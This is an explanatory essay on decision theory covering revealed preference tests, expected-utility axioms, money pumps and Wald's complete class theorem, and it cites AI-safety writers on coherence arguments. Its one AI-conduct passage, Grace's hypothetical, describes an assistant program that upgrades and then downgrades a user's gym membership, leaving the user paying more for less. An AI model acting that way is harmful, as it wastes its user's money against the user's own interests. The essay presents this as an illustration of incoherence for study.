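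That standard is very high. Popper, whose work started much of this debate, set a lower one. In *Neoclassical Economics' Immunisation Strategies Against Behavioural Economics*, Ostapiuk (2024) takes up Popper's idea of an immunising stratagem, a move that protects a theory from refutation, and finds two in economics. Economists leave utility undefined, or they count a choice as rational given the chooser's limited time, information and powers of calculation.

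But Popper allowed some ways of rescuing a theory. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory implied, astronomers proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Popper thought this acceptable because astronomers could test the proposal by looking for the planet. They found Neptune in 1846.

We can therefore judge a new description of the options by whether it lets us predict anything. If we split stew into cold-weather stew and hot-weather stew, we expect the man to order stew on the next cold day, and we are wrong if he orders salad. If we treat each evening's stew as a different option, we can't predict what he will order. Hodgson describes how easy it is to make the second kind of excuse. He writes utility as a function of what a person consumes and of everything about her surroundings. Some detail of the surroundings always changes, so a defender of utility maximisation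 can always find a difference to explain an apparent inconsistency.

Hudík argues that the theory avoids being a tautology when it is applied to large groups. Economists, he says, want to explain how a market responds to a change in prices or incomes, rather than why one person bought one thing. One shopper who buys more bread when its price rises may have changed her tastes, but a whole city's tastes are unlikely to have changed in the same week, so if the whole city buys more, we should count that against the theory. This makes it harder to explain away failed predictions as changes in taste. But the usual prediction, that people buy less of a good when its price rises, is a poor test of maximisation, since Gary Becker showed in 1962 that consumers who choose at random tend to obey it too.

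### Two shopping trips

Individual choices can provide a sharper test if we settle how to describe the options beforehand. According to *GARP for Kids*, Samuelson showed in 1938 that one could think about rational choice using only observable data, and Hendrik Houthakker, Sidney Afriat and Hal Varian later worked out exactly which data are consistent with maximising utility. In the standard setting, the options are bundles containing set amounts of certain goods, and we observe the prices and what the shopper buys.

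Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) note in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a constant utility function fits any set of purchases. The usual remedy is to require that utility always increase when a shopper has more of everything.

Suppose a shopper buys only rice and beans. On her first trip, rice costs 1 a kilo and beans cost 2. She spends 12 on 2 kilos of rice and 5 of beans. On her second trip, the prices are swapped, and she spends 12 on 5 kilos of rice and 2 of beans.

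On the first trip, the bundle she later bought, (5, 2), would have cost 5 + 4 = 9. With the remaining 3 she could have added a kilo of each, making 6 kilos of rice and 3 of beans. She chose (2, 5) instead, so (2, 5) must give her at least as much utility as (6, 3), which gives more than (5, 2). On the second trip, (2, 5) would have cost 4 + 5 = 9, and she could have added a kilo of each to get (3, 6). She bought (5, 2), so by the same reasoning (5, 2) must give her more utility than (2, 5). These two rankings contradict each other, so no increasing utility function fits both trips.

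The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends this to any number of trips. A shopper reveals a preference for bundle A over bundle B if she buys A when B would have cost no more, and a strict preference if B would have cost less. GARP forbids any chain in which she reveals a preference for A over B, for B over C, and so on back to A, with at least one strict preference. A shopper can satisfy GARP for every pair of bundles and still violate it with three or more.

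It is easy to see that anyone who maximises an increasing utility function obeys GARP, because utility can't keep going up, or staying level, around a circle and end higher than it began. Afriat proved the converse in 1967. For any finite list of purchases, the following are equivalent:

- Some preference ranking fits the purchases, and for every bundle there is another close to it that the shopper likes better.
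- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers u₁, u₂, … and positive numbers λ₁, λ₂, …, one of each for every trip, such that for any two trips s and t, u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (the cost of bundle s at trip t's prices − the amount spent on trip t).
- A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits the purchases.

The third condition is the most convenient for calculation. We can read u_t as the utility of the bundle from trip t, and λ_t as what an extra unit of money was worth to the shopper on that trip. Her choices then require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible if both λs are positive.

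A second shopper faces the same prices and buys 6 kilos of rice and 3 of beans on the first trip, then 3 of rice and 6 of beans on the second. On each trip the other bundle would have cost 15, which she couldn't afford, and the condition holds with both u values equal to 0 and both λ values equal to 1. The utility function from Afriat's proof is then the smaller of rice + 2 × beans − 12 and 2 × rice + beans − 12. Nothing she could have afforded on either trip scores above 0, and both of her purchases score 0.

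This utility function lets us say something about a trip we haven't seen. Suppose both goods now cost 1 and she has 9 to spend. Buying 7 kilos of rice and 2 of beans would violate GARP. That bundle would have cost 11 on her first trip, when she spent 12 on (6, 3), so she revealed a strict preference for (6, 3), which she can also afford now. The same reasoning rules out buying more than 6 kilos of either good, so she must buy between 3 and 6 kilos of rice, which is a third of the possible range. In *Empirical Revealed Preference*, Crawford and De Rock (2013) describe forecasts of this kind and note that the permitted range tends to shrink as we observe more purchases.

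The last condition in the theorem also shows that assuming her utility is concave adds no content. Concavity means, roughly, that she doesn't prefer extremes to averages. If any suitable preference ranking fits her purchases, a concave utility function fits them too, so no list of purchases of this kind could show that the assumption is false.

Whether choices violate GARP still depends on how we describe the options. Perhaps our first shopper took up a new diet between the trips, or the beans were stale the second time. But anyone who explains a violation this way has to say what changed, and we can often check whether it did.

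### How much a test rules out

People do fail these tests. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) reviews the experiments. Reinhard Sippel gave subjects ten budgets over eight goods, all of which they had to consume during the session, and 57% of them violated GARP. In a study by Philippe Février and Michael Visser with five budgets and six kinds of orange juice, 30% of subjects violated it.

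Many of the violations were small. Economists often measure their size with Afriat's index, roughly the share of a shopper's money that she spent efficiently. Our first shopper scores 9/12, or 0.75, because on each trip she could have bought the other bundle for three-quarters of what she spent. Very few of Sippel's subjects had severe violations by this measure. When Aurelio Mattei counted only scores below 0.95 as failures, fewer than 4% of his subjects failed.

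Researchers have also tested schoolchildren, patients in a psychiatric hospital, drunk volunteers and, more recently, language models. Andreoni and colleagues report that almost all the patients were consistent, and that even very drunk subjects did fairly well. Drinking may do little harm to economic rationality, or the test may have been easy to pass.

A test of utility maximisation can be impossible to fail. Suppose a household faces the same prices two years running and spends all of its income, which is 12 in the first year and 15 in the second. It couldn't have afforded the second year's bundle in the first year, so it can reveal a preference for the second bundle over the first but never the reverse. Its choices therefore can't form a cycle or violate GARP, and the finding that it maximises utility is as empty as Macaulay's premise. Richard Blundell, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford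 pointed out that real annual data often look a little like this, because incomes grow while relative prices stay fairly stable.

Stephen Bronars proposed a way to measure how hard a test is to pass. He simulated shoppers who choose at random, with every point on the budget line equally likely, and counted how many violated GARP. We can work this out by hand for the two trips with rice and beans. The budget lines cross at 4 kilos of each good, and a random shopper fails only if she buys less than 4 kilos of rice on the first trip and less than 4 kilos of beans on the second. On the first trip she could buy up to 12 kilos of rice, so the chance that she buys less than 4 is 1/3. The chance for beans on the second trip is also 1/3, so she fails with probability 1/9. Eight in nine random shoppers pass, so passing is weak evidence that someone is maximising anything.

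In 1991 Reinhard Selten, a game theorist, suggested subtracting one number from the other:

index = share of people who pass − share of all possible choices that would pass.

If every real shopper passes our two-trip test, the index is 1 − 8/9, or about 0.11. If only 80% pass, it is about −0.09, and the theory has done worse than random guessing. For the household with the growing income, the index is 0 because every possible choice passes. A theory scores near 1 only if it rules out almost every possible choice and people still choose what it allows.

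Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, applied Selten's idea to a large panel survey of Spanish households' spending on a broad range of goods. They worried that a high pass rate might reflect either the theory's success or a test that almost any behaviour would pass, and that the pass rate alone can't distinguish the two. They concluded that allowing for the difficulty of the test can radically change how well the theory appears to perform.

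A shopper who picks points uniformly along a budget line is a crude stand-in for a person who doesn't maximise utility. Real choices cluster, so Andreoni and colleagues prefer to draw simulated shoppers from the choices that people actually made. They also ask how close a consistent shopper came to failing. Our second shopper would violate GARP only if we enlarged her budgets by more than a quarter, since the bundle she couldn't afford cost 15 and she had 12. Someone who bought 4.2 kilos of rice and 3.9 of beans, and then the reverse, would violate it after an increase of just over 2.5%. Both passed, but the test was much more sensitive to small inconsistencies in the latter's choices. For the same reason, a design can be good even if few people fail. In one experiment on generosity, fewer than 10% of subjects violated GARP, but many made choices near the points where the budgets crossed,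 where a small departure from consistency would show up.

In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2026), Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti address how many purchases we need to see, a question all these measures leave open. They imagine a shopper who makes ten trips at ten sets of prices without violating GARP. She may be rational, or she may have satisfied GARP by chance, like a student who passes a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing.

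This answer assumes that the prices and incomes we observe are drawn at random, and that the shopper's purchases change smoothly, so a small change in prices or income can't make them jump. Her choice rule is a function that takes prices and income and returns a bundle. With enough observations, any smooth rule that matches them all is very likely to be close to her true rule on average, including at prices we never saw. If her true rule is far from every utility maximiser's, then probably no maximiser's rule matches the data and she fails the test, which a true maximiser always passes.

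They can therefore state how many observations are enough to detect, with any chosen probability, a shopper whose rule differs from every maximiser's by at least ε. This number grows roughly like (1/ε) raised to the power ℓ + 3, where ℓ is the number of goods. With four goods the power is seven, so detecting a deviation half as large may take about 128 times as many observations.

Simulations by Gauthier and colleagues are more encouraging. They took consumers who maximise a simple utility function, distorted their purchases by varying amounts, and looked for the smallest sample that would detect at least 90% of these consumers. Halving the distortion increased the required sample by only about 37%. But the simulated prices varied more than prices usually do in real data, which makes violations easier to find. The method also requires the analyst to know how sharply purchases can respond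 to prices, and the researchers describe their theorems mainly as results about what one could learn in principle.

In the same simulations, detecting a departure from utility maximisation in general took the most data. It took less for a narrower theory, which also required that a shopper with twice the income buy twice as much of everything, and the least for the narrower theory that people maximise expected utility.

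## What do the axioms of expected utility rule out?

The claim that someone maximises expected utility excludes more than the claim that they maximise utility, because it also covers their choices between gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows exactly what it excludes. Their four axioms concern a person who compares lotteries:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, she either prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
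- **Transitivity.** If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence.** If she likes A at least as much as B, then she likes "A with probability p, otherwise C" at least as much as "B with probability p, otherwise C", whatever C and p are.
- **Continuity.** If she ranks B between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

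An agent maximises expected utility, for some utility function on the outcomes, if and only if her preferences satisfy all four axioms.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to show how we could find your utility function. Suppose you like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and you find a guaranteed trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam. If we give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok's utility must be 0.75. We can then predict choices you haven't made. A coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.375, so you should prefer a 40% chance of Cardiff and a 60% chance of Amsterdam, which has an expected utility of 0.4. If you'd rather keep the coin toss, your preferences violate the axioms.

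Continuity rules out treating one outcome as infinitely worse than another. Many people say they would never risk their lives for $10, however small the risk, but they would probably cross a street to pick up a $10 note, despite the tiny chance of being hit by a car.

Whether completeness rules anything out depends on what we mean by a preference. If preferring an option just means choosing it, the axiom excludes nobody, because anyone who faces two options must end up with one. If a preference is a judgement that one option is better, the axiom is hard to satisfy. For example, you may be unable to say whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to live to sixty, and yet not think the two equally good.

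### Paying to go round in a circle

The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump, which is meant to show that people with circular preferences will lose money through their own choices. Suppose Tom prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a cent for the swap. He has an apple. A trader offers him a cherry for the apple and a cent, then a banana for the cherry and a cent, then an apple for the banana and a cent. Tom accepts every time and ends up with an apple again, three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

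Tom can deny that he went in a circle. He may feel that a banana he got in a swap is a different thing from a banana he kept. In that case there are six outcomes rather than three, and his choices reveal these preferences:

- a cherry he got for an apple, over an apple he kept when he could have had a cherry;
- a banana he got for a cherry, over a cherry he kept when he could have had a banana;
- an apple he got for a banana, over a banana he kept when he could have had an apple.

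No outcome appears in more than one comparison, so Tom's preferences contain no cycle. He has maximised his utility all along if every fruit he swapped for has a utility of 1, every fruit he kept has a utility of 0, and a cent has very little utility.

Redescriptions of this kind are sometimes correct, even though they sound like excuses. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) describes a traveller who pays to go to Paris and then pays to come home. She ends up where she started with less money, so the airline could claim to have money-pumped her. But she wanted to visit Paris for a bit and then come home, so her preferences are about whole trips rather than places.

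We can test Tom's excuse by offering him new choices. If he enjoys swapping, he should pay a cent to swap his apple for another just like it. If he refuses, a love of swapping doesn't explain what he did. The traveller would presumably refuse to pay for a flight that circled for two hours and landed back at her own airport, which fits our account of her.

The money pump also depends on how people choose. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, points out that someone who takes the first acceptable option can have circular preferences without ever paying to trade around the circle. He also cites a review of more than a hundred studies of people who broke the axioms, which found no evidence that anyone had pumped money out of them.

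### The price of regret

Redescription can also reconcile apparent violations of independence with the axiom. In 1953 Maurice Allais published a problem in which many people's choices violate independence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, someone chooses a gamble and then draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the prize depends on both the gamble and the ticket.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
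|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 2 to gamble 1, because they don't want to risk a certain $2,400 for an extra $100. But they also prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4, because they will probably get nothing anyway and the extra risk seems small.

Independence forbids this combination. Tickets 35 to 100 pay the same in gambles 1 and 2, and the same in gambles 3 and 4, so they shouldn't affect either choice. Without them, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 to gamble 4. In terms of a utility function u, preferring gamble 2 to gamble 1 requires

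0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0),

and preferring gamble 3 to gamble 4 requires the opposite inequality. No utility function on amounts of money satisfies both.

A common reply is that the $0 in gamble 1 is a different outcome from the $0 in gamble 3, because someone who gets nothing from gamble 1 gave up a certain $2,400 and will regret it. We can therefore give "$0 with regret" its own utility. If a person's utility for money equals the number of dollars, both choices maximise her expected utility as long as $0 with regret has a utility below −900, meaning she would rather lose $900 than get nothing and regret it.

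So far this explanation has content. If the utility of $0 with regret is −1,000, she should switch to gamble 1 when its top prize rises to $2,510, because gamble 1 then has an expected utility of 2,402.3, while gamble 2 still has 2,400. But if we decide after every failed prediction that her regret must be stronger than we thought, the explanation loses its content.

Other theorists weaken the independence axiom instead of redescribing the $0 outcome. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory lets people differ in how willing they are to trade a chance of something good for a risk of something bad, so it permits the common choices in Allais's problem. It still requires transitivity, so it isn't empty, but its supporters have to give up independence as a requirement of rationality.

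### Who decides which differences count?

Redescribing the outcomes can remove any cycle of preferences. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, we can split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". Her preferences then fit a single ranking, with "A when the alternative is B" at the top, followed by B, C, and "A when the alternative is C". The psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1975 that the axioms are principles of rational choice only under an intended interpretation that specifies what the outcomes are.

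The philosopher John Broome describes a man called Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be on a mountain. If staying at home as a coward and staying at home with a clear conscience count as different outcomes, his preferences are transitive, and they seem reasonable.

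Filipović contrasts Maurice with Herb, an investor who cares only about his returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of odd feelings that depend on which two companies he is comparing. If we split Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", Herb's preferences become as consistent as Maurice's.

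Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In another version of his proposal, we may draw whatever distinctions we like, but people must be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Staying at home is worse when it is cowardly, so Maurice may count it as two outcomes, one cowardly and one not. Which shares Herb turned down presumably makes no difference to how good his investment in Fiat is, so he can't divide that outcome in the same way, and his preferences are irrational.

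Transitivity then rules out Herb's preferences, but only because we have judged what is worth caring about. Many decision theorists wanted to avoid such judgements. They follow David Hume in thinking that no preference is irrational by itself, and add only that some combinations are. Broome argued that their position is unstable, because without a rule like his they have to allow any pattern of choices.

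It is also unclear how to apply Broome's rule. Filipović imagines that if Maurice stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and that he would feel silly doing so after refusing to go to the mountains. If feeling silly justifies a distinction between outcomes, we need a reason why Herb's feelings about Fiat don't.

In 1996 the philosopher James Dreier tried to do without these judgements. He let people split outcomes as finely as they like, but he also asked about preferences they could never act on. One of these is Maurice's preference between going mountaineering and staying at home when Rome is the only alternative. Maurice can't face that choice, because if he could go mountaineering, Rome wouldn't be the only alternative. But he can imagine staying at home without the cowardice and decide whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. If he would, he passes the test.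 If he has never noticed that his preferences are circular, or doesn't care how his options are related, his preferences are irrational.

A person can fail Dreier's test, but their choices alone can't show this, because someone with suitable preferences about imaginary options can choose in any pattern and still pass. Filipović argues that Herb would pass. Herb likes a Fiat when it is offered alongside a Renault but not when it is offered alongside a Volkswagen, so he may well prefer a Fiat offered alongside a Renault to a Volkswagen. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, doubts that people should have to examine imaginary pairs like this before they describe their own options.

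Mamou thinks that a description should include everything relevant to the person before we apply the axioms, and that we should use a separate theory to decide which descriptions are good. Filipović replies that Herb cares which shares are on offer together, so he too will count as consistent under a description that includes everything relevant to him.

Grace judges coherence by the agent's actual motives. In her example, an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something worse than the $5 membership. If the program really wants its user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, but weighs these differently in each comparison, then it is incoherent, even though we could explain its behaviour by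 saying that it likes agreeing to things. On this view the axioms constrain combinations of behaviour and preferences, so we need some way to find out what the preferences are. Grace acknowledges that it isn't obvious what inside a creature corresponds to a preference.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues more generally that the idea of consistency within a set of choices is "essentially confused", and that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, you accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but you would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered you a choice of tea or cocaine. The weak axiom of revealed preference forbids you to reject tea because an option you don't want was added, but here you have also learned something about your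 host from the offer.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, try to build the outside reference into the formal theory. They represent a norm by listing the items it forbids on each menu. "Don't take the last apple" forbids an apple when only one is left and allows it when there are two. A person's choice must then be at least as good, in a single ranking, as everything else the norm allows on that menu. The party guest who took an orange instead of the last apple meets this condition.

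Bossert and Suzumura's framework allows almost any norm, as long as it leaves something to choose on every menu. If we write the norm after watching somebody choose, we can forbid every option they didn't pick, and then all their choices satisfy it. Their choices can violate the norm if we fix it beforehand. Bossert and Suzumura don't claim that every norm is a good one, so we still have to judge which norms to accept.

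Filipović would distinguish outcomes less finely. He counts two outcomes as different only if a person can choose, trade and end up with them regardless of what else was on offer. A stolen $100 differs from a gift of $100, but staying at home is the same outcome whatever Maurice turned down. Transitivity then rules out many patterns of preference, including Maurice's. Since Maurice seems reasonable, Filipović concludes that rationality does not always require transitivity.

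He also argues that finer descriptions undermine the money pump. Maurice can have transitive preferences over the split outcomes and still pay to go to Rome instead of the mountains, pay again to stay at home, and pay a third time to go mountaineering once that offer makes staying at home cowardly. Broome thinks this is a cheat, because the trader has changed what Maurice has. Filipović replies that the trader knows nothing Maurice doesn't, and that a rule of rationality with practical value should protect him from this kind of trade.

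Some theorists accept that the axioms don't exclude anybody. They use expected utility to organise a description of someone's beliefs and desires, and give up using it to judge whether the person is rational.

Consequentialism, the view that an act is right if and only if it has the best consequences, raises a similar problem. Critics object that a judge could then be right to convict an innocent man to prevent a riot. A defender can reply that convicting an innocent man is a terrible consequence. Consequentialism would be empty if every moral theory could be recast in this way, but *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) proves that some can't be if everyone must use the same ranking of possible worlds. Suppose a theory forbids each of us to break a promise, even to stop two other people from breaking theirs. My ranking must then treat one promise broken by me as worse than two broken by others,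 and yours must treat one broken by you as worse than two broken by others, so we can't share a ranking. A theory that allows dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong, can't be recast either, because at least one of a finite number of acts must have the best consequences. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* disputes part of this, arguing that a shared ranking can accommodate rules like the one about promises if we assess outcomes from a first-person point of view.

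### Does everyone else lose?

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, raises an objection that would stand even if we agreed on how to describe outcomes. Writers on AI risk often claim that "coherence theorems" show that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examined the theorems these writers cite and argues that none of them shows this.

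Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the axioms to a utility function and doesn't concern losses. Neither do theorems that derive both a person's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but only for people whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, and they don't restrict preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem in statistics concerns dominated strategies but assumes complete and transitive preferences.

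That leaves money pumps, which are arguments with debatable assumptions rather than theorems. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book with a money pump for each of the four axioms, but his pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. So Thornley focuses on completeness.

Suppose someone can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. She might be indifferent, in which case she would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. But if she still has no preference when the dollar is added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

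The pump against her starts when she has the egg and a trader offers her the album for it. She doesn't prefer the egg, so she may accept. The trader then offers her the egg minus a dollar for the album, and she may accept again, because she doesn't prefer the album to that either. She now has the egg minus a dollar, when she could have kept the egg and the dollar.

Thornley answers that she *may* accept both offers but doesn't have to. She can follow a rule of never taking anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg, she would then refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album.

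The rule never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming. For it to do so, she would have to refuse one option because it is worse than the egg and take another that she likes even less. By transitivity, the second option would also be worse than the egg. But since she knew what offers were coming, she would have kept the egg in the first place.

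One reply is that decision theory treats agents as black boxes. If an agent behaves as though she had decided that the egg and the album were equally valuable and then stuck to that decision, she counts as having complete preferences, however she thinks about the choice.

Thornley responds that we can't predict whether an agent will change its behaviour until we say what its preferences are about. Someone who pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if he cares about flavours, and he may stop. If he cares about sequences of trades, like the traveller to Paris, he has no reason to stop. Once we have settled this, incomplete preferences can show up in behaviour.

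For example, suppose we start two copies of an agent with Thornley's rule, one with the egg and one with the album. The first may swap its egg for an album, and the second may swap its album for an egg minus a dollar. No utility function on the items explains both swaps. The album would have to be worth at least as much as the egg, and the egg minus a dollar at least as much as the album, so the egg minus a dollar would have to be worth at least as much as the egg, though the agent prefers to keep the dollar. But neither copy has broken the rule, and each ends up with something it likes no less than what it started with.

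Grace argues, without relying on a theorem, that incoherent agents tend to waste resources, which gives them or their makers an incentive to remove the incoherence. This makes coherent behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it. She notes that the incentive can't be very strong, because people are still incoherent about Allais's gambles. An agent that follows Thornley's rule wastes nothing by its own standards, so it has no such reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. But a trader who dealt with both copies would gain a dollar, and anyone who owned both and cared about the dollar would have a reason to change them.

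## Do complete class theorems show that rational agents must be Bayesian?

Of the theorems Thornley examined, Abraham Wald's complete class theorem is the one that connects dominated strategies with expected utility. Wald was a statistician, and in the 1940s he studied people who have to act on data. A decision rule tells such a person what to do for each thing they might observe. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. It is a Bayes rule if it minimises expected loss under some prior, meaning some assignment of probabilities to the states. Rougier (2015), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, states Wald's result for finitely many states and actions:

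A decision rule is admissible if and only if it is a Bayes rule for some prior that gives every state a positive probability.

Many statisticians refuse to use priors. Under the conditions of a complete class theorem, if they choose an admissible rule, they act as somebody with a prior would. If they don't, some other rule does at least as well whatever the truth is, and better in at least one case. This doesn't show that a rational agent must hold probabilities and update them on evidence, because a statistician can choose an admissible rule without doing either.

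### One flip of a coin

Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads 80% of the time. You see one flip and guess which kind it is. You lose 1 if you are wrong and nothing if you are right. There are four possible rules for guessing, and the table gives the average loss of each rule for both kinds of coin.

| Rule | Loss if fair | Loss if biased | Bayes rule when the prior on "fair" is |
|---|---|---|---|
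| Always guess fair | 0 | 1 | at least 8/13 |
| Always guess biased | 1 | 0 | at most 2/7 |
| Biased on heads, fair on tails | 0.5 | 0.2 | between 2/7 and 8/13 |
| Biased on tails, fair on heads | 0.5 | 0.8 | never |

The third rule, the sensible one, is wrong half the time if the coin is fair and a fifth of the time if it is biased. The fourth rule reverses the third. It is inadmissible because the third rule does equally well if the coin is fair and better if it is biased. None of the first three rules dominates another.

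To check the last column, let p be the prior probability that the coin is fair. The expected loss is 1 − p for "always fair", p for "always biased", and 0.5p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.3p for the sensible rule. The sensible rule beats "always biased" when p is above 2/7 (about 0.29) and "always fair" when p is below 8/13 (about 0.62). Outside that range, you are so confident about the coin that one flip shouldn't change your guess.

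The theorem has content here. If people can choose at random, it excludes more than the backwards rule. Suppose you guess "biased" with probability a after heads and b after tails. Unless a is 1 or b is 0, you can raise a slightly and lower b by the same amount. You will then be wrong just as often with a fair coin and less often with a biased one. Someone who ignores the flip and guesses at random has a = b = 0.5, so her rule is inadmissible.

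A single guess can't show that anyone's rule is inadmissible, though. Whichever way the coin lands, either guess fits some admissible rule. We also need to know what the person would have guessed after the other result.

### The proof as a picture

We can plot each rule as a point, with its loss for a fair coin on the horizontal axis and its loss for a biased coin on the vertical axis. The four rules are the corners of a parallelogram, with "always fair" at the top left, "always biased" at the bottom right, the sensible rule at the lower corner between them, and the backwards rule at the upper one. Choosing at random between rules gives a point between theirs, so the points for all possible rules fill the parallelogram.

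A rule is admissible if no other point in the parallelogram is both no higher and no further right than its own, because any such point would be at least as good with both kinds of coin. The admissible rules are therefore the points on the two lower sides, which run from "always fair" down to the sensible rule and on to "always biased".

In this picture, the points with the same expected loss under a prior p lie on a straight line with slope −p/(1 − p). Moving the line towards the lower left reduces the expected loss, so we find the Bayes rules for p by moving it as far that way as we can while it still touches the parallelogram.

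We can now easily prove one half of the theorem, that no rule dominates a Bayes rule. A dominating rule would have a lower expected loss under the same prior, because the prior gives a positive probability to the state where it does better. But the Bayes rule already has the lowest expected loss under that prior.

The other half starts from an admissible rule. Its lower-left region and the parallelogram meet only at the rule's own point, and neither has any dents, so by the separating hyperplane theorem a straight line can run between them. The line can't slope upwards, because it would cut through the lower-left region, so its slope is −p/(1 − p) for some p. That p is the prior we need. At the sensible rule's corner, any slope from −0.4 to −1.6 works, which gives the priors from 2/7 to 8/13. With more than two states the picture has more dimensions, but the argument is the same.

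Without the requirement that every state have a positive probability, a Bayes rule can be inadmissible. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and you are certain that it is two-headed. Your expected loss from always guessing "two-headed" is then 0, so that rule is Bayes. But it is inadmissible, because switching to "fair" after tails does better if the coin is fair and no worse if it is two-headed.

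### Helping instead of exploiting

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski thinks this theorem supports Bayesian decision theory better than money pumps and Dutch books, the usual arguments. In *Complete Class*, Demski (2018) objects that those arguments rely on hypothetical games with money. Believing something isn't the same as being willing to bet on it, and he sees no purely consequentialist reason to make one's decisions consistent with thought experiments. The person with the backwards rule, by contrast, does worse in the problem she actually faces. We can also show her the mistake by offering her the sensible rule, which helps her.

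In one of his examples there are two possible worlds and nothing to observe. The first action is worth 2 in either world. The second is worth 1 in one world and 10 in the other, and the third has those values reversed. Neither of the other actions dominates the first, but no prior makes the first the best choice. Tossing a coin between the other two is worth 5.5 on average in both worlds, so an agent that takes the first action gives up 3.5 on average whichever world it is in.

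This is a good reason to avoid inadmissible rules once the problem is set up. But Demski wants a foundation for probability, which shouldn't assume probabilities at the start, and the coin problem assumes that a biased coin lands heads 80% of the time. His remedy is to make the result of the flip part of the state, which gives four states: fair and heads, fair and tails, biased and heads, biased and tails.

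In the coin problem, however, this change removes all the content. The backwards rule is right in "fair and heads" and "biased and tails", and the sensible rule is right in the other two states, so neither dominates. The backwards rule is a Bayes rule for someone who expects a fair coin to land heads and a biased one to land tails. Even random guessing is admissible, because it is wrong half the time in each of the four states, and any change that helps in one state hurts in another. Before, we could call the backwards rule a mistake only because we knew how often each kind of coin lands heads.

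Demski's example of the safe 2 involves no observations, so it still works after this change. It does rely on the odds of the coin toss between the other two actions, but he sketches a way to remove that assumption too.

### What the theorem takes as given

We also fixed the loss before looking at anybody's guesses. If the guesser enjoys being wrong, the backwards rule is admissible and the sensible rule isn't. If she doesn't care whether she's right, every rule is admissible. And if the loss may depend on the flip as well as the guess and the coin, we can make any deterministic rule admissible by assigning a loss of 0 to the guesses it makes and 1 to all others, as Shah did with histories.

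Even when a person's loss looks sensible, we can't read off their beliefs from their choices. In 1987 the statistician Herman Rubin argued that choices don't let us separate a prior from a utility function. Suppose Ann and Bob must guess from flips whether a coin is fair or biased. Ann thinks both equally likely and loses 1 for either mistake. Bob is 80% sure that the coin is fair, but he loses 4 if he calls a biased coin fair and only 1 for the opposite mistake. Multiplying each probability by its loss gives Ann 0.5 for both mistakes and Bob 0.8 for both (0.8 × 1 and 0.2 × 4). They will therefore make the same guess whenever they see the same flips. Someone who watched Bob and assumed he had Ann's losses would conclude that he thought the coin as likely to be biased as fair. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, a neuroscience paper from 2012, notes that the theorem guarantees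 at least one pair of prior and cost function for each admissible rule, and that there may be others.

The prior can also differ from one problem to the next. Suppose someone always guesses "fair" on Monday and "biased" on Tuesday. Each rule is admissible, and if she sees different coins on the two days, she may have different beliefs about them. If it is the same coin, her total loss is 1 whether it is fair or biased. Using the sensible rule on both days would give a total loss of 1 if the coin is fair and 0.4 if it is biased, so her behaviour is inadmissible. But the theorem excludes it only if we treat both days as one problem with one unknown state.

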